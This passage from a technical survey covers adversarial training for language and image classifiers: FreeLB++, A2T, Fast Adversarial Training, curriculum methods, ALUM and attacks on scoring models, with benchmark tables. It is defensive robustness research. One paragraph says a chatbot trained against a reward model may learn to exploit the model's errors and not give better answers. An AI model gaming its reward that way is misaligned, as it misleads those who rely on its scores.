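FreeLB++ is the team's variant of FreeLB. It drops the projection that keeps the perturbation inside the ball and takes more steps, 30 on AGNEWS and 10 on IMDB. Without the projection, the number of steps limits the perturbation instead of the radius, because $t$ steps of length $\alpha$ can move it at most $t\alpha$ from where it started.

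A separate experiment on the radius supports the same conclusion. Raising the radius from 0.01 to 1 increased accuracy under TextFooler from 21.8% to 45.2% for projected gradient descent and from 30.5% to 45.8% for FreeLB. At a radius of 1, removing the projection changed nothing. As the number of steps increased, FreeLB++'s clean accuracy peaked at 5 steps and its accuracy under attack peaked at 30.

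BERT-Attack is the exception on AGNEWS, where FreeLB++ did slightly worse against it than FreeLB, and widening FreeLB's radius from 0.01 to 1 lowered accuracy from 43.6% to 42.5%. BERT-Attack chooses substitutes that fit the sentence, and their embeddings need not be near the original word's, which may be why a larger radius did not help. But FreeLB++ gained 18 points against BERT-Attack on IMDB, so distance can't be the whole explanation.

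ASCC and DNE build their search regions from synonym lists, and they were less accurate when those lists differed from the attacker's. When they used the attacker's list, DNE's accuracy under TextFooler on AGNEWS rose from 28.7% to 44.9% and ASCC's from 28.2% to 39.0%. Both were still below FreeLB++, which uses no list. Robustness from embedding training therefore carries over to changed words, but only partly, since TextFooler still succeeded in 46% of its attempts against FreeLB++ on AGNEWS.

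### Training on cheaper word substitutions

A defender could train on altered texts instead of perturbed embeddings, but generating those texts is slow. TextFooler needed 17,268 seconds to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews, so attacking a training set of 20,000 would take four days for every epoch. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, designed a faster attack, A2T, for this purpose.

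TextFooler's ranking of the words takes one pass through the model per word. A2T ranks them all after a single forward and backward pass, using the size of the gradient at each word's embedding $e_i$:

$$I(x_i) = \|\nabla_{e_i} L(\theta, x, y)\|_1.$$

It then replaces words in that order with near-synonyms from word vectors, and checks whether the meaning has changed with a smaller sentence encoder that needs a tenth of the memory. These changes cut the time for 1,000 reviews to 5,988 seconds. A2T also generates its texts once before each epoch, rather than before every update, and stops when they number a fifth of the training set. In a test on IMDB, attacking more of the training set did not make the model more robust.

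The table shows how often five attacks succeeded against BERT before and after A2T training. Training used only the first attack. PWWS and PSO draw their synonyms from dictionaries that A2T does not use.

| Attack | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes | Yelp | SNLI (entailment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% | 53.3% → 15.6% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
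| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% | 76.7% → 75.9% |
| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |
| PSO | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 92.1% → 89.1% |

A2T helps a great deal against its own attack on every dataset. It also helps against the other attacks on IMDB, but does little against them on the short texts of Rotten Tomatoes and SNLI, apart from a modest gain against PSO. So the robustness gained by training on real words can also fail to carry over to an attack that uses different words and a different search method.

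A model's accuracy on old adversarial texts is also a poor guide to how well it resists new attacks. Yoo and Qi collected IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool an ordinary BERT, and the A2T model classified 94% of them correctly. When TextFooler generated new attacks against the A2T model itself, it succeeded 66% of the time.

Clean accuracy on IMDB rose slightly, from 93.97% to 94.49%. A variant that took replacement words from a masked language model, which predicts missing words from context, lowered it to 93.05%. Yoo and Qi suspect that such replacements often change the meaning, so the model trains on wrong labels.

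### Fast Adversarial Training

The 30 steps of FreeLB++ make training slow. Yang, Liu and He (2025), in *Synonym-unaware Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, argue that most of those steps are redundant. For each of 1,000 IMDB reviews, they computed a one-step and a multi-step perturbation and compared the signs of the entries. Over 90% of the signs agreed, compared with about 50% expected by chance, both in an ordinary BERT and in one trained with projected gradient descent.

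They measured this resemblance rather than deriving it. It probably arises because the loss is close to linear over such short distances, so the gradient changes direction little between steps and the extra steps mostly repeat the first. However, agreement in sign is a loose measure of similarity. If all the entries had the same size and 90% of the signs matched, the two perturbations would still point about 37 degrees apart.

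They also compared perturbations of the same review in successive epochs of training, and found that 77% to 97% of the signs stayed the same. Fine-tuning probably changes the model too little in one epoch to alter which directions are harmful. Fast Adversarial Training makes use of this by storing each text's perturbation $\delta'$ and starting the next one in the same direction:

$$\delta_0 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{nd}}\; U(0, \epsilon_0) \odot \operatorname{sign}(\delta').$$

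Here $n$ is the number of words, $d$ the number of entries per embedding, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The signs come from the last epoch and the sizes are random. One gradient step of length $\epsilon$ follows, with no projection:

$$\delta = \delta_0 + \epsilon\, \frac{\nabla_{\delta_0} L}{\|\nabla_{\delta_0} L\|_2}.$$

The model trains on the text at this point, and the method stores $\delta$ for the next epoch. With the published settings, $\epsilon_0 = 0.05$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$, most of the perturbation comes from the step, and the stored signs slightly improve its starting point. An earlier version of the work, *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Liu and He, 2024), includes a variant that recomputes the perturbations only every few epochs and reuses the stored ones unchanged in between.

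Each update takes two backward passes, while projected gradient descent with five steps takes six. Thirty epochs therefore take about as long as ten epochs of projected gradient descent. The table shows BERT's accuracy under the TextFooler attack.

| Collection | Ordinary fine-tuning | Projected gradient descent, 10 epochs | Fast Adversarial Training, 10 epochs | Fast Adversarial Training, 30 epochs |
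|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 24.5% | 26.3% | 37.8% | 70.8% |
| AGNEWS | 20.5% | 37.2% | 37.1% | 62.3% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 5.3% | 28.1% | 29.1% | 48.3% |
| DBpedia | 19.0% | 66.5% | not reported | 92.0% |

Clean accuracy was unchanged or slightly higher. Under BERT-Attack, the 30-epoch model scored 55.1% on IMDB, 48.0% on AGNEWS, 33.0% on QNLI and 81.3% on DBpedia.

Most of the improvement comes from the longer training. After ten epochs, the method is roughly level with projected gradient descent on two of the three datasets with figures for both. When Yang and colleagues also gave projected gradient descent 30 epochs, which took three times the computation, it scored slightly higher than their method with random starting points and slightly lower than the full version. The stored signs add 3.5 points under TextFooler on IMDB, but they lower the score by 2.3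 points on AGNEWS under TextBugger, an attack that mixes misspellings with word swaps. For the first three datasets, the figures for ordinary fine-tuning come from an earlier paper's ten-epoch runs, so some of the gain might come from training longer by any method.

The perturbations are also small, with a length of at most 0.25, and results changed little as $\epsilon$ varied from 0.1 to 0.4. Small perturbations applied for long enough seem to work as well as large ones or better, although the 2021 benchmark attributed most of the gain to large perturbations.

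The training also helped against GBDA, a white-box attack that uses gradients to search over distributions of words. On IMDB, GBDA left an ordinary BERT with 0.4% accuracy and the 30-epoch model with 46.8%. The training gave almost no protection against MAYA, which rephrases whole sentences as well as replacing words, and so changes the number and order of the tokens. MAYA left the ordinary model with 4.3% accuracy and the 30-epoch model with 8.8%.

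These robust accuracies can't be compared with those of the 2021 benchmark, or of any other study, because the attack settings differ. For ordinary BERT on IMDB under TextFooler, the reported figure was 13.6% in Jin and colleagues' 2019 paper, 10.3% in the 2021 benchmark, and 24.5% in the 2022 paper that supplied the baseline here.

### What larger perturbations cost

FreeLB++ improved both clean and robust accuracy on the two datasets in the 2021 benchmark. In *Adaptive Adversarial Training for Balancing Model Robustness and Standard Performance* (September 2025), Zhu, Liu and colleagues reported that this does not hold in general. When they trained BERT on the film-review sentences of SST-2 with increasingly large steps, robust accuracy rose and clean accuracy fell, until the steps were so large that training failed to converge.

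They explain the trade-off with a Taylor expansion. Suppose each step is $\delta_t = \alpha \nabla L$, ignoring the projection and the rescaling. To first order, it raises the loss by $\delta_t \cdot \nabla L = \|\delta_t\|^2/\alpha$. After $k$ steps, the loss that projected gradient descent trains on is roughly

$$L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \frac{1}{\alpha} \sum_{t=1}^{k} \|\delta_t\|^2.$$

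The first term is the ordinary loss and the second is the adversarial part, which dominates as the steps grow. FreeLB averages the loss over its steps, so later steps count for less and the total weight of the adversarial part falls from $k$ to $(k+1)/2$. This fits the SST-2 results, where projected gradient descent was more robust but less accurate, and FreeLB still converged at step sizes that made projected gradient descent fail.

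Their remedy is to learn a weight for each step, choosing the weights that raise the loss most. On SST-2, this raised FreeLB's accuracy under TextFooler from 9.98% to 15.69% and lowered its clean accuracy from 92.20% to 91.63%. On IMDB and AGNEWS, the changes were small and sometimes negative.

Text length may be one reason the two studies disagree. SST-2 sentences average 17 words and IMDB reviews about 200, so a perturbation with the same total L2 norm moves each word embedding about 3.4 times as far in an SST-2 sentence as in an IMDB review.

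Zhu, Liu and colleagues also tested on Adversarial GLUE, a set of altered texts that Wang and colleagues had filtered by having people check the labels. On its sentiment sentences, ordinary BERT scored 31.32% and projected gradient descent 39.13%. FreeLB scored 30.13%, so its small gain under TextFooler did not carry over to these texts. Learned weights raised FreeLB to 38.53%.

Adding real substitutions to the training data had a much larger effect. Their version of projected gradient descent rose from 16.06% to 52.5% under TextFooler on SST-2 when the training set included texts altered by TextFooler. They attribute the jump to leaked information, since attacks share lists of replacement words. Embedding perturbations had evidently covered only a small part of what a model could learn from those texts.

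### A defence without adversarial examples

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Flooding-X*, used flooding, which Zhu and Rao later applied to robust overfitting, as a defence in its own right, with no perturbations at all. Once the loss is near the chosen level $b$, training alternates between steps that lower it and steps that raise it. With learning rate $\eta$ and gradient $g$, a step down followed by a step up gives

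$$\theta_{n+1} \approx \theta_{n-1} - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, \nabla_\theta \|g(\theta_{n-1})\|^2.$$

The two steps together shrink the gradient, which moves the model to a region where small changes in the parameters hardly affect the loss. Robustness requires the loss to be flat in the inputs. The two kinds of flatness are related because the embeddings are themselves parameters, but experiments must again determine whether the loss stays flat as far away as another word's embedding.

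The results are very sensitive to $b$. To choose it, Liu, Zheng and colleagues look for the moment when the model begins to overfit. They divide each batch by class and compute the average cosine similarity between the gradients of different classes in different batches. While the similarity is positive, learning from one batch also helps with the others. They set $b$ near the training loss at which the similarity changes sign.

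In its original tests, Flooding-X raised accuracy under TextFooler from 24.5% to 40.5% on IMDB and from 10.8% to 34.9% on SST-2, where projected gradient descent reached 16.6%. An epoch on SST-2 took 272 seconds with flooding, 260 with ordinary fine-tuning and 1,305 with projected gradient descent. If these figures are right, embedding perturbations may work partly by preventing overfitting. But Zhu, Liu and colleagues got only 12.60% when they ran Flooding-X on SST-2 in 2025. Both teams used BERT-base and TextFooler, and their undefended models scored within three points of each other, so the defence itself seems hard to reproduce.

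### Defences that mislead the attack

High robust accuracy can also mean that the attack searched badly. TextFooler and similar attacks use changes in the model's confidence to guide their search for word substitutions. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) found that a model with badly calibrated confidence can disrupt this search, whether or not its designers intended that, and so look more robust than it is.

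Suppose a model gives the right label a logit of 20 and a swap lowers it to 18. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, both probabilities round to exactly 1, so the attacker can't tell that the swap helped. Temperature scaling fixes this by dividing the logits by a constant before converting them to probabilities. Dividing by 10 gives 0.88 and 0.86, and the search can continue. The model's predictions stay the same because scaling doesn't change which label ranks first. Raina and colleagues recommend including this step in every robustness test.

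The 2021 benchmark contains a similar case. SAFER, a defence that classifies many randomly reworded copies of a text, had 31.8% accuracy under TextFooler on AGNEWS when it averaged the copies' logits and 78.6% when it counted their votes. The copies nearly always get the same label, so the vote share is close to 0 or 1 and gives the attacker little guidance. The benchmark therefore used averaged logits in its main comparison.

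Training for 30 epochs may well make a model overconfident, which could explain some of the advantage of Fast Adversarial Training. But the model was also far more accurate than the ordinary model under GBDA, a gradient-based attack, which suggests that much of the advantage is real. Its accuracy on IMDB was still 24 points lower under GBDA than under TextFooler.

### Retrievers, rerankers and reward models in 2026

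Nearly all the figures so far come from classification with BERT-base, a 2018 model with about 110 million parameters. In February 2026, Tamber and colleagues published a broader test on models that score texts. They used a retriever built on BERT, which finds passages relevant to a query, a reranker built on Qwen3-0.6B, which ranks those passages, and a reward model built on Llama-3.2-3B, which rates a chatbot's answers. They trained each model in several ways and ran every attack against every version.

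Three of the attacks edit an irrelevant passage, or a worse answer, until it outscores the right one. The first makes random misspellings and word edits, the second swaps tokens with guidance from HotFlip, and the third uses words proposed by a masked language model. A fourth attack adds an unrelated sentence to a good text and succeeds if the score goes up. A fifth, used only on the retriever and reranker, pastes the query into an irrelevant passage and succeeds if that passage ranks first.

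Embedding training takes one gradient step from a random point in an $\ell_2$ ball. The other methods train on edited, swapped, extended or paraphrased texts. The table shows the reranker at medium training strength. For editing attacks, it gives the average number of edits needed, counting a failed attack as 512, so higher is better. For insertions, it gives the attack success rate, so lower is better.

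| Training of the reranker | Random edits | HotFlip swaps | Language-model swaps | Inserted sentence | Inserted query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 122 | 62 | 88 | 21.1% | 3.08% |
| Embedding perturbations | 168 | 76 | 91 | 20.1% | 3.29% |
| Random edits | 270 | 106 | 115 | 23.0% | 3.05% |
| HotFlip swaps | 202 | 178 | 111 | 21.8% | 2.96% |
| Inserted content | 112 | 52 | 83 | 0.20% | 0.03% |
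| Paraphrases | 114 | 55 | 88 | 21.1% | 2.57% |
| All but paraphrases | 273 | 151 | 116 | 0.32% | 0.03% |

Adversarial training in embedding space also protects against random edits, somewhat less against HotFlip swaps, and very little against the more natural word swaps proposed by a language model. In the reward model, the correlation between the strength of this training and the number of edits needed for a successful attack was 0.40 for random edits, 0.35 for HotFlip swaps and 0.17 for language-model swaps. The other two models show the same order. Training on actual edits or swaps gave more protection against all three attacks, including those not used in training.

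Embedding training fails against insertions, as one would expect, because its perturbations can't add a token. A stronger setting raised the success rate of inserted queries against the reranker from 3.08% to 4.86%. Against the reward model, inserted sentences succeeded 2.33% of the time with ordinary training and 3.97%, 1.99% and 4.01% of the time at three increasing strengths of embedding training. For the retriever, the success rate fell slightly, from 31.2% to 27.0%, at the highest strength, but training on insertions at medium strength lowered it to 10.2%.

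Embedding training still worked well as a regulariser. At medium strength, it gave the retriever and the reranker a lower loss on unaltered texts than any other method, including the combination.

None of these defences stops an attacker who can keep trying edits. HotFlip swaps eventually succeeded on every passage against every version of the retriever, so the number of edits is more informative than the success rate. Tamber and colleagues tested a retriever trained heavily on random edits with different attack budgets. With 64 candidates per step and 128 steps, random edits succeeded 9.28% of the time against this retriever and 72.16% of the time against the model without this training. With 256 candidates and 512 steps, the rates rose to 78.01% and 99.66%.

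Larger models were not reliably more robust either. In a family of reward models without known adversarial training, inserted sentences raised the score 0.46% of the time at 1 billion parameters, 0.56% at 3 billion and 2.01% at 8 billion.

Even without a deliberate attacker, a chatbot trained to earn high scores from a reward model may learn to exploit the model's errors instead of giving better answers. Tamber and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot once with an ordinary reward model and once with a reward model that had received the combined training. An AI judge preferred the chatbot trained with the more robust reward model in 46.3% of comparisons and the other in 42.6%, a small but statistically significant difference.

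## Training with a curriculum of perturbations

FreeLB++ usually takes 10 or more search steps for each perturbation, starting with the first update. On short sentences, large perturbations can prevent training from converging. Curriculum adversarial training introduces perturbations late or strengthens them gradually. The idea comes from curriculum learning, the older practice of showing a model easy examples before hard ones. Adversarial training doesn't require sorting examples by difficulty, because a larger perturbation makes any example harder.

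### Why a strong attack can stop a model from learning

Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner (2021), in *SAT*, trained a small network on handwritten digits with a max-norm radius of 0.45 instead of the usual 0.3. Ordinary adversarial training gave 11.22% accuracy on both clean and attacked digits, because the network produced the same output for every image. Changing the optimiser, the learning rate or the random seed did not help at any radius of 0.35 or more. At 0.45, networks trained with three curriculum methods reached about 98% accuracy on clean digits and 54% to 66% under attack.

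Training in this situation favours a constant answer because no perturbation can change it. With ten classes, a constant answer gives the right label a probability of about 0.1, so its loss is about 2.30 with or without an attack. Suppose a half-trained network gives the right label a probability of 0.5 on a clean digit, but the attack lowers this to 0.02. The loss under attack is then 3.91, which is higher than the loss for the constant answer, so training pushes the network back towards the constant answer.

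Sitawarin and colleagues blame the shape of the loss. If the ordinary loss is smooth, its gradient hardly differs between two nearby settings of the parameters, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. For the adversarial loss $L_\epsilon$, the corresponding bound has an extra term:

$$\|\nabla_\theta L_\epsilon(\theta_1) - \nabla_\theta L_\epsilon(\theta_2)\|_2 \le C_1 \|\theta_1 - \theta_2\|_2 + 2\epsilon\, C_2.$$

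The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ describe how fast the ordinary gradient changes with the parameters and with the input. The last term does not shrink as the two parameter settings approach each other, because a tiny update can change which perturbation is worst and make the gradient jump. A larger perturbation radius allows larger jumps. The bound is loose, so it shows that these jumps can happen but not how often.

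Even when strong attacks don't stop training, they can make the finished network less robust. In *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) trained a network on CIFAR-10 for 120 epochs against a ten-step attack. When they used a one-step attack for the first 20 epochs instead, the finished network was more robust. They suspected that the original network had overfitted to strong adversarial examples early on.

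### What a schedule can change

An engineer can schedule at least four things:

- when perturbations begin, for instance after a period of ordinary training;
- the perturbation radius, which can grow from zero;
- the number of gradient steps in the inner maximisation;
- how far an example may go past the decision boundary, where the model's prediction changes from one label to another.

Sitawarin and colleagues wrote most of these schedules as one problem:

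$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \psi(x + \delta) \le \lambda.$$

Here $\psi$ measures how difficult the perturbed example is, and the limit $\lambda$ rises during training. Once $\lambda$ is high enough to have no effect, the method becomes ordinary adversarial training.

### Raising the number of steps

*Curriculum Adversarial Training* (Cai, Du and colleagues, 2018) divides the training of image classifiers into lessons. Lesson 0 uses clean images. Lesson $l$ uses projected gradient descent with $l$ steps of length $\epsilon/l$, so even lesson 1 can reach the full radius $\epsilon$, and later lessons only make the search finer. After each epoch, the method measures the share of validation images that the network classifies correctly under every attack of 0 to $l$ steps. When this share has not risen for ten epochs, the method restores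 the best parameters found so far and starts the next lesson. The last lesson was 7 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

As the lessons moved on to stronger attacks, the networks lost accuracy under the weaker ones. After lesson 7 on the house numbers, accuracy under six- and seven-step attacks was almost 100%, but after lesson 9, accuracy under the six-step attack was below 10%. Cai and colleagues therefore used batch mixing, in which each batch contains equal shares of examples from all the attack strengths so far. They also added quantization, which rounds every pixel to one of 16 levels before the image reaches the network and so leaves the attacker fewer distinct images to try.

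Under a collection of attacks with up to 100 steps, the complete method reached 65.93% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one network and 69.27% with another. Plain adversarial training reached 45.39% and 46.18%, respectively.

| Training method | Accuracy under attack, no rounding | With rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 45.39% | 46.27% |
| Batch mixing without a curriculum | 38.69% | 39.90% |
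| Curriculum | 41.09% | 62.78% |
| Curriculum with batch mixing | 2.85% | 65.93% |

Without rounding, the curriculum made the network less robust, and adding batch mixing left it with almost no robustness. The network trained with both still classified 73.36% of images correctly under all attacks of up to seven steps. It had learned to resist the attacks used in training but failed against longer ones, although Cai and colleagues had designed the curriculum to prevent overfitting to one attack.

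The gain from rounding is also doubtful. A rounded value stays the same under most tiny changes, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives a gradient attack no direction to search. Sitawarin and colleagues found that the method suffers from gradient obfuscation, in which a defence hides the useful gradients but does not remove the adversarial examples. The 66% and 69% figures are therefore poor evidence of robustness.

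Wang, Ma and colleagues retested the rising number of steps on a larger network. Accuracy was 46.06% under a 20-step attack, against 45.8% for the network of Mądry and colleagues, and 42.28% against 46.8% under a stronger attack named after Carlini and Wagner. Accuracy on clean images was ten points lower. They argued that the number of steps is a poor measure of difficulty, since extra steps can overshoot the worst point. Their own measure estimates how much further the loss could rise from the current point $x'$:

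$$c(x') = \max_{\|z - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; (z - x')^{\top}\, \nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y).$$

A value of $c$ near zero means the search has almost finished. Their schedule stops the search for each image when $c$ falls below a threshold, and lowers the threshold from 0.5 to zero over the first 100 epochs. This gave 48.70% under the 20-step attack and 47.27% under the stronger one. But when Sitawarin and colleagues tested the method on another wide network under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, it scored 45.38%, compared with 49.72% for plain adversarial training.

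### Stopping soon after the model errs

A full-strength search can push an image far past the decision boundary, into a region full of clean images from another class. The network then has to give different labels to neighbouring images. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) called this the cross-over mixture problem in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* and proposed friendly adversarial training to avoid it.

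Their method checks the prediction after each gradient step. Once the prediction is wrong, the search takes $\tau$ more steps and stops, where $\tau$ ranges from 0 to 3. If the prediction stays correct, the search runs for the usual $K$ steps. The difficulty rises without a preset schedule, because a new network errs after a step or two and so trains on weak perturbations, while a more robust one takes more steps to fool. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that the average number of steps rose during training. It still stayed below $K$, so the method also saves computation.

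On CIFAR-10, their network classified 89.34% of clean images correctly and 46.82% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, compared with 87.30% and 46.80% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Doubling the training radius raised accuracy under attack to 48.65% but lowered clean accuracy to 87.00%. An ordinary network of similar design classified 95.2% of clean images correctly, so their conclusion that robustness does not have to reduce accuracy is too strong.

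Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, tested early stopping of the search with all other settings fixed. Their version raised $\tau$ by one at each of two epochs, for which they tried three different pairs. They also tried growing the radius from zero over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Ten-step attack | AutoAttack |
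|---|---|---|---|
| Full strength throughout | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| Early-stopped search | 85.67–86.56% | 52.65–53.22% | 45.96–46.60% |
| Growing radius | 82.64–82.78% | 53.27–53.65% | 48.17–48.48% |

Stopping the search early raised clean accuracy by three to four points and lowered robust accuracy by about two to two and a half. Under the ten-step attack, the loss in robust accuracy was less than half as large, which may be why it seemed negligible at first. Increasing the radius made no real difference. Pang and colleagues also found that a slight change in weight decay could lower robust accuracy by more than seven points, which is more than the gain reported for most new methods.

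### Capping the loss

Curriculum-based loss smoothing, a method from Sitawarin and colleagues, limits how wrong the model can be on the examples used in training. In its better version, an example's difficulty is the highest probability the model gives to any wrong label minus the probability it gives to the right one. Difficulty ranges from −1, when the model is confident and right, to 1, when it is confident and wrong. The limit $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 during training, and the search for a perturbation stops when the example's difficulty exceeds $\lambda$.

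With two classes, a lead of $\lambda$ leaves the right label with a probability of $(1-\lambda)/2$, so the limit caps the loss at

$$-\log \frac{1-\lambda}{2}.$$

The loss cap is 0.69 when $\lambda = 0$, which is also the loss of a fifty-fifty guess. It rises to 1.39 when $\lambda = 0.5$ and disappears when $\lambda = 1$. At the start of training, an attack therefore cannot raise a partly trained model's loss above that of a constant fifty-fifty guess, except for a small overshoot in the last step.

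| Images and training radius | Plain: clean | Plain: AutoAttack | Capped: clean | Capped: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 86.18% | 49.72% | 86.84% | 50.75% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 60.77% | 24.54% | 62.95% | 24.56% |
| CIFAR-10, 24/255 (smaller network) | 41.68% | 15.21% | 52.58% | 12.24% |
| Imagenette (larger photographs), 16/255 | 49.10% | 28.00% | 72.20% | 31.25% |
| Handwritten digits, 0.45 | 11.22% | 11.22% | 97.87% | 58.50% |

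At the usual radius of 8/255, the cap changed robust accuracy by at most about a point. At larger radii, it greatly improved clean accuracy, and on the digits the network did not learn without it. Plain adversarial training was a strong baseline because the team stopped each run before it overfitted, and it beat the older curricula in many of the tests.

### ALUM: ordinary pretraining, then perturbations

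Researchers usually apply far weaker perturbations to text than to images, so a language model is less likely to fall back on a constant answer. The best-known text curriculum, ALUM, was designed to save computation instead. In *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) wanted to use adversarial training during pretraining, where every extra pass through the model adds a lot of computation. They therefore trained BERT normally at first and added perturbations only in the second half.

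During pretraining, BERT learns to predict words hidden from a text. ALUM adds virtual adversarial training in the second half of pretraining, which penalises changes in the model's own predictions when the embeddings are perturbed. Liu and colleagues preferred this to a loss based on the hidden word because several words may fit the gap. If the hidden word in "a very ___ film" is "good", a loss based on that word would penalise "funny", even though it is also a sensible prediction. They gave the virtual adversarial penalty ten times the weight of the ordinary loss in pretraining and equal weight in fine-tuning.

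In ALUM, each perturbation begins as random noise, takes one gradient step and stays within a max-norm radius of 0.00001. Pretraining lasted one million steps, with the adversarial penalty applied only in the last 500,000. An adversarial step needs two more forward passes and one more backward pass than an ordinary step. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, an adversarial step takes seven units of computation instead of three, and the whole run takes as much computation as about 1.67 million ordinary steps. Liu and colleagues compared ALUM with a standard BERT trained for one million steps and another trained for 1.6 million, which took roughly as long as ALUM.

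They then fine-tuned all three models in the ordinary way. SQuAD 2.0 adds questions that have no answer in the text. F1 measures the overlap between the model's answer and the right one.

| Test | BERT, 1 million steps | BERT, 1.6 million steps | ALUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | 88.5 | 89.6 | 90.8 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | 76.5 | 77.8 | 80.2 |
| MNLI (accuracy) | 84.5 | 85.0 | 85.8 |
| ANLI (test accuracy) | 47.4 | 47.8 | 50.1 |
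| Adversarial SQuAD, added sentence (F1) | 54.0 | 56.2 | 60.4 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy) | 39.5 | 40.3 | 44.0 |

Longer ordinary training produced almost half of ALUM's gain over the standard model on SQuAD 1.1, about a third on Adversarial SQuAD, and less than a fifth on ANLI and HellaSwag. Extra computation therefore accounts for only part of ALUM's gain, and for less of it on the harder tests.

These three harder tests are fixed collections of texts. People wrote the ANLI examples to fool earlier models, Adversarial SQuAD adds a misleading sentence to each passage, and the makers of HellaSwag selected wrong endings that had fooled other models. Nobody searched for new mistakes in ALUM itself, so the scores do not measure robust accuracy in the strict sense. The gain of 4.2 points over the longer control on Adversarial SQuAD is still notable, because embedding perturbations did not reliably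 protect the scoring models of Tamber and colleagues against inserted text. However, ALUM may have improved reading comprehension in general, since it also did better on ordinary questions.

Liu and colleagues also continued the pretraining of RoBERTa for 100,000 steps. Ordinary continued training raised the large model's MNLI accuracy only from 90.2% to 90.3%, while ALUM raised it to 90.9%. On ANLI, ALUM scored 57.0%, compared with a published 49.7% for RoBERTa, but that comparison doesn't include a RoBERTa model given the same amount of extra ordinary training.

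None of these experiments isolates the effect of the order. Every adversarial run began with an ordinarily trained model, so the gains may come from the penalty rather than its late start. A fair test would apply the penalty from the beginning for about 710,000 steps, which would take as much compute as ALUM. Swapping the two halves would not be enough, because the learning rate fell steadily towards zero and the adversarial half would then get the higher rates. Liu and colleagues say the order made SMART's proximal term, which keeps updates small, largely unnecessary, but they give no figures for this.

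*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) describes a similar design with GPT-2 Small, an early generative model. The adversarial and standard versions start from the same trained model and are trained further on the same billion tokens in the same order. The attack takes ten steps within a fixed radius of 5% to 10% of the average embedding length. This design controls the data more strictly than ALUM did, but again no version is trained adversarially from the start.

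### Undoing the last word swap

*Improving Robustness of Language Models from a Geometry-aware Perspective* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2022) applied friendly examples to words. The method substitutes words in a training text until the model errs, then restores the last word it replaced. For example, if the third swap flips the prediction, the friendly text keeps the first two swaps and undoes the third. The model still classifies this text correctly, but one more swap would fool it.

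To test the idea on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences, one classifier was trained only on texts that had crossed the decision boundary and another only on the friendly versions. Both fitted their training texts almost perfectly. On unaltered test sentences, the first scored about 15% and the second about 93%, although each pair of training texts differed by a single word.

With two classes, 15% is much worse than guessing, so the first model had learned something close to the opposite of the task. This is probably because the original model disagreed with the label of every text that crossed the boundary, so a model could fit the whole training set by contradicting it. The result exaggerates the danger for ordinary use, in which engineers mix attacked texts with the originals. Training on that mixture gave a clean accuracy of 92.2%, against 92.4% for standard fine-tuning.

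Geometry-aware adversarial training adds the friendly texts to the training set and perturbs the embeddings of both the original and the friendly texts. The total loss combines the losses on the clean originals, the perturbed originals and the perturbed friendly texts. Since the word swaps have already moved each friendly text close to the boundary, a short gradient search should be enough. The table compares versions of BERT. PSO is the attack that uses dictionary synonyms.

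| Training of BERT | IMDB: clean | IMDB: TextFooler | SST-2: TextFooler | SST-2: PSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.2% | 30.7% | 32.8% | 23.9% |
| Originals and attacked texts | 91.4% | 34.6% | 46.7% | 31.4% |
| FreeLB++, 50 steps | 92.3% | 50.2% | 45.5% | 38.4% |
| Geometry-aware, 1 step | 91.8% | 58.3% | 45.8% | 29.9% |
| Geometry-aware, 10 steps | 92.0% | 50.7% | 49.5% | 34.5% |
| Geometry-aware, 30 steps | 92.4% | 59.0% | 52.5% | 39.7% |

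On IMDB under TextFooler, one gradient step on the enlarged training set beat 50 steps of FreeLB++ by eight points. But ten steps did worse than one, which doesn't fit the explanation, and Zhu, Gu and colleagues say the one-step result needs further study. On SST-2, one step did no better than training on attacked texts, and under PSO it did worse than FreeLB++. The 30-step version performs more consistently well but loses most of the expected saving in computation.

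The SST-2 ablation under the TextBugger attack is more informative. With one gradient step, accuracy was 39.6% using the original texts, 42.7% after adding boundary-crossing texts and 49.0% after adding friendly texts. With 30 steps of FreeLB++, it was 47.4%, 51.5% and 53.8%, respectively. Adding boundary-crossing texts to the 30-step version also lowered clean accuracy from 93.4% to 90.9%, while adding friendly texts lowered it only to 92.7%. Undoing the last swap therefore has a benefit beyond that of adding training text.

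However, this supports limiting the difficulty of examples, not raising it over time. Zhu, Gu and colleagues generate the friendly texts once, before adversarial training begins, to save computation. The decision boundary moves as the model learns, and they acknowledge that texts chosen to lie near the old boundary may not suit the new one.

### Does the order help language models?

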